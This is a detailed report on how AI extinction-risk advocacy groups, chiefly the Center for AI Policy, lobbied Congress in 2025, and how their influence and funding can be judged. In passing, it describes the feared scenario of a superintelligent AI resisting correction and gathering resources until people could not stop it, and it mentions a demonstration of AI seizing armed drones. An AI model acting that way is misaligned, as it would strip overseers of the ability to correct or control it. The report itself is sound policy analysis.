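# How groups warning of human extinction from AI lobbied the US Congress in 2025

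## How Congress was approached on extinction risk in 2025, and how influence can be judged

In 2025 a handful of small nonprofits tried to persuade Congress that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Extinction-risk advocacy means persuasion by groups whose main concern is that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The groups met congressional aides, held briefings on Capitol Hill, hired lobbyists, commissioned opinion polls and asked supporters to write to their representatives. Conditions were unfavorable because the new Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress wanted fewer rules on AI, and technology companies had far more lobbyists.

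These groups mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Developers train AI systems rather than programming their behavior line by line, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee what goals a trained system will pursue. The groups argue that a system more capable than its makers could, if its goals conflicted with theirs, resist correction and gather resources until people could no longer stop it. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, said three dangers worried his group most: biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI, and a gradual loss of human power. Catastrophic risk is a broader category that also includes very large harms that some or most people would survive.

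### The groups and their tax status

US tax law affects how each group may approach Congress. A 501(c)(3), named for a section of the tax code, is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but the law limits its lobbying and forbids it to support candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an essay addressed to donors, argues that giving up the deduction is worthwhile. A 501(c)(4) can also keep its donors' names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized election groups on the safety side for doing this. For tax purposes, lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation, so a charity's briefings to congressional aides on the dangers of superintelligence don't count toward its lobbying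 limit if they leave out particular bills.

Six of the groups put extinction or loss of control first:

- The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that closed during 2025, wanted mandatory private audits of the most advanced AI systems and a small federal office with the power to block a release.
- The AI Policy Network is a 501(c)(4) whose lobbying filings, as congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* summarizes them, name "uncontrolled superintelligence" as a public-safety risk. Legis1, a legislative tracking service, lists its requests as testing, nonproliferation, security readiness and liability. Daniel Colson founded both the network and the AI Policy Institute, a 501(c)(3) that conducts polls and educates lawmakers.
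- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a 501(c)(3) in Berkeley, California, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.
- ControlAI, which began in Britain and started briefing Congress in mid-2025, seeks a global prohibition on superintelligence. It gives no tax category in its account of its US work.
- PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), organizes volunteers and lobbies for a pause on the most advanced AI until development is safe. It also wants a treaty.
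- The Future of Life Institute, a 501(c)(3) with a lobbying affiliate, organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. It wants a prohibition on superintelligence, and it works on other dangers too, among them nuclear war.

Another three lobby on AI more broadly:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), describes its purpose as keeping US leadership in AI and guarding against threats to national security. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include tighter export controls on AI chips, hardware that disables a chip in an unauthorized country, and protection for whistleblowers.
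- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, wants a "thoughtful governance framework", in the words of its mission page, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Its policies run from deepfakes and labor statistics to tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Encode, a 501(c)(4) according to congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, grew out of a youth organization that Sneha Revanur started in high school in 2020. It supports safety laws in the states as well as in Washington.

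This division is based on what each group tells Congress, which may differ from what its staff privately fear. The Action Fund's sister charity published a well-known statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, yet the fund talks to lawmakers mostly about chips and China. ControlAI, by contrast, supports only policies that deal with extinction, so it declines to back moratoriums on data centers. The distinction matters because a meeting about deepfakes between Americans for Responsible Innovation and a senator, for example, would not be evidence that the senator had ever heard the case for extinction risk.

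### Who handles AI in a congressional office

A representative's personal office may employ 18 full-time and four part-time staffers, while a senator's staff ranges from fewer than 20 to more than 60, according to SGIM's *The Role of Congressional Staff* (2018), a guide from a physicians' society. Many of these staffers answer the press or help constituents deal with federal agencies. A legislative assistant, who follows a set of policy subjects for the member, usually handles AI. The Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's research body, analyzed 144 job advertisements for legislative assistants. Offices expected them to handle between one and nine issues, draft bills, write speeches and constituent mail, and meet advocacy groups. They typically asked for no more than two years' experience on Capitol Hill.

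If a staffer with nine subjects works 2,000 hours a year, each subject gets a little over four hours a week on average. AI is often only part of one subject, technology, which also includes child safety, copyright, chips and jobs. An argument that gets the staffer's attention must then go up to the legislative director, who supervises the assistants and normally briefs the member.

Few of these staffers have technical training, and they have little independent help. In the 1990s, Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for two decades. Beth Noveck (2025) testified to the House in December 2025 that committee staff were roughly 40 percent below their 1980 level. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that aides come to him knowing only that the boss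 "wants to do something on AI." This gives an opening to any outsider with a clear proposal, and companies were much better placed to use it. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of the federal total, reported working on AI in 2025. Of the 100 organizations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations or their trade associations.

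Committees have their own staff, and their powers differ from those of individual members. A member can introduce a bill on any subject without anyone's permission, cosponsor a colleague's bill, or send a public letter to a company. A committee must keep to its assigned subjects, and its chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the agenda. Committees decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and most bills get neither. A small group that persuades one member's office can therefore get a bill introduced fairly quickly, but the bill may then go no further. Felix De Simone, who lobbied for PauseAI US, met with offices of both parties and gave special attention to members of relevant committees, including House Science and Senate Commerce. Advocates also try to attach proposals to the annual defense and spending bills, which Congress regards as essential to pass.

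Hearings and briefings are easy to confuse. A hearing is an official committee session with invited witnesses and a public record. A briefing is a meeting or panel for members or staffers that leaves no official record, and an advocacy group can organize one itself.

### The deregulatory turn

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order that made American "AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Advocates adapted their language. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) quoted the new aim in its March comments to the White House, while also asking that powerful systems "stay under human control." A commenter on the essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, who had been meeting Republican staffers,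 wrote that they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk but were waiting for the administration's official position. The administration published that position in July in its AI Action Plan, which directed agencies to remove rules that slow AI down. The plan also called for research on controlling AI and for federal testing of advanced models for national security risks, which safety advocates could cite in support of their own proposals. Meanwhile, Republican leaders and much of the industry pressed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) gave the usual argument that without federal action, a few states would set the rules for the whole country. Congress took up proposals to bar states from regulating AI in the summer and again late in the year, and in December Trump signed an executive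 order against state AI laws. Groups that had been lobbying for new federal rules spent part of the year defending state laws.

### A scale of evidence

Advocates, donors and journalists often speak of "impact" on Congress without saying what they mean. Reach is evidence that a message got to a member or staffer. Influence is evidence that a bill, hearing, vote or public position would have been different without the outreach. The signs that advocates offer can be put in order, from the weakest to the strongest:

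1. Contact: an advocate meets, briefs or writes to a member or staffer.
2. Attention: the member or staffer responds in a way that costs some effort, such as a second meeting or a request for draft text.
3. Public words: the member speaks publicly about the risk, or a committee gives an advocate a witness seat.
4. Text: an advocate's wording appears in a bill.
5. Credit: the bill's sponsor publicly credits the advocate.
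6. Enactment: the text becomes law.

Contact and attention show reach. The other four bear on influence, though each proves less than it seems to.

Almost all figures for contact with Congress come from the groups themselves, often in appeals for money, and they don't always count the same thing. ControlAI reports in one place that it has briefed over 100 members and staff since mid-2025, and in another that it has given over 100 briefings. Neither figure shows whether the person briefed was a senator or a junior aide. Meetings are also fairly easy to get. Green-Lowe acknowledged that even unwelcome advocates can often see a low-level staffer, because refusing them would give more offense than humoring them, though he argued that his own group had gone well beyond that stage.

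Staffers' attention is hard to interpret because courtesy is part of their job. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of some 50 to 70 meetings before 2025, warns that no staffer will tell a visitor "you wasted my time." Repeated meetings with senior aides and unprompted requests from the office are better signs of interest. Green-Lowe reported both, but offices collect ideas for the defense and spending bills from many outside groups every year, and inviting a group to submit one does not commit them to anything.

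Members' public statements can be checked, but they rarely show what prompted them. The AI Policy Institute says that over 30 members have publicly engaged with superintelligence, loss of control or similar topics without dismissing them, and that very few people in or around Congress were discussing these topics at the start of 2025. It claims "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift." The count is plausible, but the claim of credit is more doubtful, because the institute made it while raising money and other events could also explain the shift. In those months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Washington, and the heads of American AI companies were predicting superintelligence within years. Either could have changed the mind of a member who never met the institute. Some members, such as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had published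 a framework for regulating AI in September 2023, needed no persuading. Advocates have good reason to spend their time with sympathetic offices like theirs, and may influence the timing or wording of a member's speech without changing its substance.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to judging influence from bill text. Green-Lowe wrote that three offices had accepted his group's edits to their draft bills, and that naming them would be "a serious breach of DC norms." He may well be right about both, but outsiders cannot compare the drafts. The same norms can hide real successes, so a thin public record does not show that a group achieved nothing. Groups also make overlapping requests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund asks for whistleblower protection, and so does Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Our Priorities*, so a bill that protects whistleblowers does not by itself show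 whose advice the sponsor took. An unusual phrase or a dated draft would be much better evidence, especially if the group had published model legislation (bill text for a member to introduce or borrow from) before the sponsor acted.

A bill's sponsor is in a position to know who influenced it, but giving credit is easy, and sponsors like to show broad support. Their press releases commonly list organizations that endorsed a bill after others had written it. Green-Lowe's group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their releases. The quotations show that those offices found the endorsement useful, but not that the group shaped the bills.

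The fact that a provision became law does not show why Congress passed it. Some of the results that groups claim are not law at all. Encode lists among its achievements a passage in a Senate report on defense spending that directs a military research agency to prioritize work on AI reliability. Agencies generally follow such language, but it is not statute. Influence is even harder to judge when a bill is blocked, because no new text results. Encode credits its co-executive director with leading "successful efforts" against preemption, but many others took part in that fight. Encode's clearest claim concerns the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that launching a nuclear weapon must require positive human action by the president. Encode calls this "our provision." But members of both parties had introduced a bill against autonomous nuclear launch in April 2023, and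 the Pentagon had committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in such decisions. Encode may have helped get the language into the act, but US policy on this point would probably have been much the same without it.

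## The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings with congressional offices

Among the groups that lobbied on extinction risk, the Center for AI Policy gave the fullest account of its dealings with individual congressional offices. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023, and it didn't reach its full size of ten employees until January 2025. Most of the account comes from a fundraising appeal that Green-Lowe published in May 2025, when the group had only a few weeks of cash left. He gave exact numbers and named some bills and members, so outsiders can check part of what he wrote.

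### How the group approached an office

The group worked mainly through 30-minute, in-person meetings with the staffers who handled AI for a member or a committee. It hired people who knew Congress. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey had advised a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley on technology. In meetings, they explained the catastrophic risks of AI, described who else was working on them, and offered introductions to technical experts, sympathetic companies and constituents from the member's district. Green-Lowe wrote that a startling number of staffers had never heard that AI could pose such risks, or had never heard the case explained calmly and simply. The group tried to return to each office about once a quarter.

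The Center for AI Policy held panels on subjects that staffers already followed, so that it could meet staffers it did not yet know. An aide who handles copyright may well come to a discussion of AI and music but ignore an invitation to one about human extinction. The speakers were respectable and did not all agree. According to the group's events page, its panel on education included an award-winning educator, the director of an education startup, a policy manager from a software trade association and a think-tank researcher. The group's *June 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Privacy* lists an adviser from the Federal Trade Commission, a partner in a law firm, and researchers from the R Street Institute and Brookings, who discussed a pending privacy bill among other things. Green-Lowe thought that close attention to any use of AI reveals some of its dangers. The group also made new contacts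 at happy hours for staffers and researchers, and press articles made staffers more willing to accept a meeting.

One of the most common questions from interested offices was what some other organization thought of the group's policy, because few offices want to back a bill that has no chance of passing. The group kept up relations with industry, open-source developers, AI ethics advocates and the record companies' trade association, partly so that it could answer accurately. Offices also asked which part of the public the group represented, so it turned to students.

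On Monday, February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought AI safety teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to show their work to congressional staffers. *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. The group's events page later described the exhibits more dramatically, saying they included AI that could seize control of armed drones. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. He is the only member the group named as attending, but half an hour with a member is harder to get than a meeting with an aide. A former employee of the group later wrote that Foster had gone on to attend other AI safety events, and guessed that this one had made him slightly more interested. The group did not connect any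 bill or public statement of Foster's with the visit. It later expanded its student network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the fall, but it closed before then.

### The Responsible AI Act

To give offices a complete bill to look at, the group published model legislation in April 2024 and a rewritten version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, a year later. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new version would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow systems with limited uses. Before releasing a model, any other developer would have to hire an independent auditor to judge whether the model's safeguards against a catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit the developer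 would need to deploy the model.

Green-Lowe argued that audits had to be compulsory because companies that invite evaluators voluntarily can also limit what those evaluators see. Evaluators often get a preview version of a model and too little time with it. If the government could block a release over a poor audit, the auditor would have some bargaining power. The bill also gave the office special hiring powers, since it would need its own technical staff to check the auditors' work.

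The bill would also require the largest data centers to meet security standards and verify who their customers were, and wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report it. Green-Lowe pointed out that the government had no list of the country's data centers. The group wanted officials to be able to pause AI development without first spending months finding out who owned the hardware, though it was not asking for a pause. The bill would make developers, makers of add-on software and users jointly and severally liable for a catastrophe to which they all contributed. A victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, so a wealthy developer could not avoid paying by shifting responsibility to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, while private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1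 billion in tangible damage. The government could also act at once against an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control, and the bill provided for compensating innocent parties.

Much of this was already in the 2024 version. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists a federal administration, hardware monitoring, emergency powers, protection for whistleblowers, and both criminal and civil liability. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) mentions civil liability but not criminal liability. According to Green-Lowe, the rewrite relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law to make it "more Republican-friendly" now that Republicans controlled Congress. The government would still have a veto over releases, which was the part most at odds with the Trump administration's wish to remove rules.

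Green-Lowe said the group had gone as far as it could without losing its audience. When it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers gave "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but when it talked about mandatory security audits, they invited it back to meet more senior colleagues. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce it, but saw no way to help bring that about. His experience is useful evidence of how staffers reacted in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence of how they would react to a group that campaigned for a ban in earnest, as ControlAI and MIRI did later in 2025.

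No member introduced the model bill. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) quotes a Politico Pro report that the first version had no congressional sponsors when it came out, and the announcement of the second version names none. But the group had told offices they were welcome to use just part of the text, so borrowing would also have counted as success. Two proposals from 2026 look somewhat similar. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes licensed private verifiers who must alert the government within 72 hours if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so that it can consider an emergency order. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also uses licensed auditors, but it requires no government approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence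 Act*. Both proposals rely on "independent verification organizations," a term that does not appear in the group's announcements of its own bill, so their drafters probably worked from a different template.

### Checking the count

By May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It had also held eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers, according to the former employee. The Center for AI Policy's events page lists six briefings on Capitol Hill between January 2024 and March 2025, and a webinar on autonomous weapons. Jakub Kraus, who wrote the group's newsletter, mentions a later panel on AI agents in the Rayburn building. The count of eight is therefore plausible if it includes the webinar. Attendance would have averaged about 19 if nobody came twice. Many of those people came to hear about elections, privacy or schools, so the total is a poor measure of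 how many staffers heard the case for extinction risk.

The number of meetings is also plausible. It works out to about four a week over two years, which a small team could manage. But Green-Lowe also wrote that the group met "about once a quarter with most of the people" responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate, which is hard to reconcile with his total. Over eight quarters, 406 meetings is about 50 a quarter. Congress has 535 voting members, each with an office, and Green-Lowe also counted about 250 committees and subcommittees. Meeting with just over half of the members' offices every quarter would take 268 meetings. The pace surely rose as the group hired more people, but even if all 406 meetings had taken place in the last two quarters, there would have been only about 200 in each.

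Green-Lowe may have had a smaller set of people in mind. Perhaps only 80 or 90 offices and committees do serious work on AI, and fifty meetings a quarter would cover most of them. If so, the group met regularly with the staffers who mattered most to its purpose and rarely or never saw the rest, which would be a sensible way to use two lobbyists. Staffers' limited time also supports this reading. Green-Lowe has estimated elsewhere that the average staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so only an unusually interested one would give a single advocacy group the two hours that four half-hour meetings a year require.

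At 30 minutes each, the 406 meetings add up to about 200 hours of conversation. Two official reports from the same period suggest how much influence such conversations had. A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in 2024, and a House task force published a 273-page report that December. Green-Lowe wrote that many staffers and a few members had worked hard to get a full assessment of catastrophic risk into both documents. He said the words "existential" and "alignment" ended up only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. If he is right about the staffers, persuading them was not enough to change what their bosses published. The group also had to stay on good terms with those bosses. Its list of publications shows that the Center for AI Policy commended the House task force for a "landmark report" in December, and three weeks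 later placed an op-ed in *The Hill* on how Congress had "dropped the ball on AI safety."

### Edits and endorsements

Green-Lowe said that three offices, which he did not name, accepted the group's edits to their draft bills. This would be the group's most important claim if outsiders could confirm it, but the only evidence is his word. He said the edits were of the kind that would increase a safety office's powers, keep safety officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. The claim is believable, because a busy aide could easily get such details wrong and a lawyer who had written a model bill would notice. He added that the offices belonged to fairly senior members with significant influence over AI policy. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. On the scale set out earlier, the claim amounts to text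 without credit or enactment.

The group's endorsements are better documented publicly. In its last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus named eight of the dozen or so bills the group had endorsed. They included bills to protect AI whistleblowers, verify the location of exported chips, support standards for outside assessments of AI systems, and establish federal oversight of the most advanced models. None of the eight had passed by then. Green-Lowe did not say which three sponsors had quoted the group in their press releases.

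Official pages confirm that Congress noticed some of the group's support. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists it as one of eleven endorsers of a bill to set up a federal center for testing AI, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A small nonprofit's endorsement adds little for a sponsor who already has the support of the largest AI companies, except perhaps as a sign that safety advocates don't object. The Office of Rep. Julia Brownley's *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research* names the group as one of thirteen supporters of a letter on the safety of DNA synthesis. The Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* describes a letter the group itself organized in late 2024, in which twelve organizations asked congressional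 leaders to pass AI bills that committees had already approved. The measures the group had supported most strongly in the House did not become law that year.

The former employee defended endorsements by citing research that found bills with more of them tend to attract more cosponsors. The endorsements may not be the cause, since a popular bill will attract both.

### The bill on synthetic DNA

Green-Lowe was proudest of endorsing what he called the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. He wrote that his was the only organization listed in support of the bill, and that it was probably the second most important bill of 2024 on biological risks from AI. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by mail, and Green-Lowe worried that terrorists could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then buy it. The bill, formally the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), would have the National Institute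 of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop standards for screening orders. Green-Lowe put the funding at $5 million, but the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9194, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) gives $5 million annually for five years. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) acknowledged that the standards would be voluntary, though the group hoped that pressure from federal grantmakers would lead most laboratories to follow them.

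The group probably had little influence on the bill's early progress. Reps. Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, and the group published its endorsement on September 11, the day the House Science Committee approved it. The committee approved nine AI bills that day, all by bipartisan voice vote, including six that the group's statement praised and three it did not mention. The group may have spoken to the committee privately before then, but the bill does not seem to have needed much help.

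The absence of other endorsers is harder to interpret. Green-Lowe feared that members would conclude that experts did not care about the risk. But the letter that Brownley organized on DNA synthesis had the support of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program and two DNA companies, so other organizations were working on the subject. They may have seen no reason to put effort into a bill that nobody opposed.

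The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Rep. Andrea Salinas introduced a new version in April 2025. The new bill plainly descends from the old one, since a House draft still carries the 2024 bill's number at the top. The House passed it in July 2026, about a year after the group had closed. It then went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the tracking service BillTrack50, which is further than most of the bills the group supported got. Nothing in the public record suggests that Salinas or the committee relied on the 2024 endorsement, though it might have helped sustain interest in the idea between the two Congresses.

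### Representative Kean's letters

In 2024 the group also sent campaigns a questionnaire on AI safety and endorsed two candidates who answered: Caroline Gleich, who lost a Senate race in Utah, and Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., a New Jersey Republican who kept his seat. Six weeks after the endorsement, Kean wrote to the heads of major AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the questionnaire's language.

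Kean did send the letters, and the timing fits. The Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr.'s *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024) describes their content without mentioning the group. Kean asked about a Google employee accused of leaking trade secrets to Chinese companies, a hacker who got into OpenAI's systems, and Chinese firms' use of Meta's openly available models. The Center for AI Policy's earlier endorsement (2024) quoted an answer in which Kean called for cybersecurity rules to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property. The two documents share a theme, but the quoted answer is in Kean's own words, and the endorsement does not print the question, so a reader cannot tell which phrases came from the group. The endorsement also calls Kean "a vocal supporter" of stronger cybersecurity standards and praises his earlier work on AI bills. Someone with those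 views could have written to the companies after reading the news. At most, the questionnaire may have prompted Kean to ask about the voluntary commitments in particular. The letters were about theft and espionage, and the summary from Kean's office does not mention extinction or loss of control.

### Fifteen proposals for the 2026 spending and defense bills

The group's best chance of changing federal law in 2025 was through the annual spending and defense bills. Several offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for these bills, and it submitted fifteen. Some may have been similar to those in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 Action Plan, which proposed smaller steps than the model bill on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning by the developers of advanced models.

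The available records do not show what became of the fifteen proposals. Green-Lowe did not list them, the last newsletter does not mention them, and the group's catalogue of its publications, which runs to June 19, 2025, has no entry for them. Without the wording, outsiders cannot check whether it appears in the laws Congress eventually passed. Green-Lowe put following up on the proposals among the first tasks that new donations would pay for, but the donations did not come. The proposals' prospects looked poor because the group closed while Congress was still working on both bills, leaving no lobbyists to press its case when committees decided what to keep.

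The former employee said "we don't really know" whether the work had any impact. That is partly because of the group's strategy. Green-Lowe believed that advocates had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent figures such as the researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress, but the AI safety movement had no bill to offer and no network to promote one. He did not expect Congress to pass the Responsible AI Act in any particular year. He wanted staffers to know the text and trust the people behind it when a disaster or a mass movement made them want to act. The relationships would have been the hardest part to replace, and he warned that closing the group would damage them. The bill remains available, and the former employee compiled a package of the group's internal documents for anyone who wants to try again.

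## Why the Center for AI Policy closed, and how other groups were funded

In a May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe gave donors 30 days to save the Center for AI Policy. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for ten people's salaries and health insurance. It had about $150,000 left, enough for about a month. A year earlier, Green-Lowe wrote, several donors had each sent a six-figure check after one half-hour video call. He used to spend about 80 hours finding a new employee and one hour raising the money for that person's annual salary. In 2025 the group's income fell by more than half.

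He had asked eight funders for money without success, including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which later renamed itself Coefficient Giving. None offered a specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed effective, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor use of money. The few remaining possibilities were slow. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group before, would probably not pay until the fall, and it had just said it would put limits on its grants to 501(c)(4)s. At least one reader of the appeal gave $10,000, enough to run the group for a little over two days.

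The group stopped normal work at the end of May. In the last newsletter, Kraus blamed a lack of funding and said new donations might still revive the organization, but they didn't. One employee used the final week to finish an estimate of what the model bill would cost government and industry. In September a former employee published a longer account and put more of the blame on the group itself.

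### Mistakes, caution and bias

Several people who knew the funders told the former employee that the group's own shortcomings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. One was Thomas Larsen, the chief executive when the Center for AI Policy announced its launch. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen left in spring 2024 because political change had proved harder than he expected and he preferred research and writing. A commenter on the appeal guessed that funders had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left, and Green-Lowe thought this was a large part of the explanation. But by 2025 Larsen was guiding legislative strategy at the AI Policy Network, so his departure is stronger evidence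 about this group than about the value of persuading Congress.

The former employee also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy. Funders worried that a weak group would use up the limited time staffers had for the subject, and that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. A bad research paper, by contrast, usually just wastes money. The former employee replied that advocates compete for staffers' time mainly with advocates for other causes, and that AI was becoming a partisan issue anyway. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to advocacy in general and don't show whether this group was good at it.

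At least one major donor told Green-Lowe that it judged such groups by estimating how much good a law would do and how close the law had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why this counted against him, since his bill would do far more good than most. But a bill with no sponsor has barely moved toward passage, and even a very large benefit counts for little if the chance of achieving it has hardly changed. A donor who looked only at progress so far would also give little weight to his plan to have the bill ready for a crisis.

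Another commenter warned that if every well-informed funder has turned a group down, an outsider should suspect a reason that nobody will state publicly. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted the funders' judgment if anyone had told him whom he had offended or which proposals were unrealistic. The warning is sensible advice for a donor with little time to investigate, but if donors follow it, a group can lose its reputation through private remarks and never get a chance to reply.

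Green-Lowe's own explanation was that the funding system favored research. He and the former employee each offered a number in support:

- Less than 3 percent of AI safety money went to advocacy, according to the former employee. Public lists of grants suggested under 2 percent, and the former employee raised the figure to allow for unreported grants and individual gifts. The range was wide, from 1 to 15 percent. At a best guess of 2.5 percent of $800 million a year, advocacy received about $20 million.
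- There were 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, according to Green-Lowe. He went through websites and LinkedIn profiles and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic but gave no count.

The first number compares spending on direct advocacy, mostly by 501(c)(4)s, with all spending on AI safety, including expensive technical research. The second leaves out technical researchers and the Center for AI Policy's ten employees, whom Green-Lowe expected to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He kept his list of names private, so few people can check how he classified them. The original ratio has since spread without these qualifications. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, gives it as the ratio for US AI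 safety as a whole.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that the balance was wrong. Green-Lowe argued that governance research helps only if somebody carries it to decision-makers. He blamed the imbalance on the grantmakers' backgrounds. At five large funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people from research and five with political experience, treating partial experience as a fraction of a person. He sent the funders a draft a week before publishing it. Several corrected facts, but he said none answered the main criticism.

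Funders' public replies dealt with policy work in general. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he thought most concrete progress, such as controls on chip exports and companies' safety policies, had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A defender of Open Philanthropy pointed out that it had helped to create a Washington think tank and regularly consulted people with policy experience. The defender also said that finding such a person for a team of about ten was very hard. Open Philanthropy did try, with a job notice titled *(Senior) Policy Advisor* that sought one or two people from a range of political backgrounds to work on advocacy in Washington.

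### Fewer donors for a 501(c)(4)

The group's tax status also made it harder to fund. Most private foundations and corporate matching programs give only to charities. So do most donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people set aside money for charity and take the tax deduction immediately. The former employee estimated that these restrictions put about 38 percent of American giving out of reach. A charity can make grants to a 501(c)(4), but it risks its own tax status if it gives too much.

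The obstacle for individuals is that gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity under the rules for 2026. The first $25,000, or 0.5 percent of income, earns no deduction. The donor saves 35 percent of the other $975,000 in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. For the same cost to the donor, a 501(c)(4) would get only $658,750. The essay argues that this loss is acceptable because so few others can fund a 501(c)(4).

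A commenter on the essay objected that charities such as PauseAI US were also short of money, although foundations could legally fund them. If so, big funders' reluctance to pay for campaigns about extinction matters more than the tax code. The Center for AI Policy's history supports this, because it was already a 501(c)(4) in 2024, when it raised money easily, and still was when it lost its donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's new limit may explain part of the drop in funding, but not why other funders declined to give.

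### How the other groups fared

The AI Policy Network is the closest comparison to the Center for AI Policy. It had the same tax status, spoke directly to members of Congress about losing control of AI, and needed $1.17 million for its 501(c)(4) work in 2025. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, Jeffrey Starr told donors that it had received $629,000 and pledges of $125,000 over the previous 12 months, all from individuals, which left a gap of about $412,000. He asked for $100,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, and one person, Jesse Richardson, gave the whole amount. Starr could point to more than two dozen private events in a year, usually dinners, with what he called key members of Congress, which was more impressive to donors than a count of meetings with aides. So neither the tax status nor candor about extinction was enough to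 make a group of this size close.

MIRI had much more money. In its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, to end the year with $10 million in reserve, and to need about $8 million in 2026. Meeting the target would bring its reserves to two years of spending. A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million in donations.

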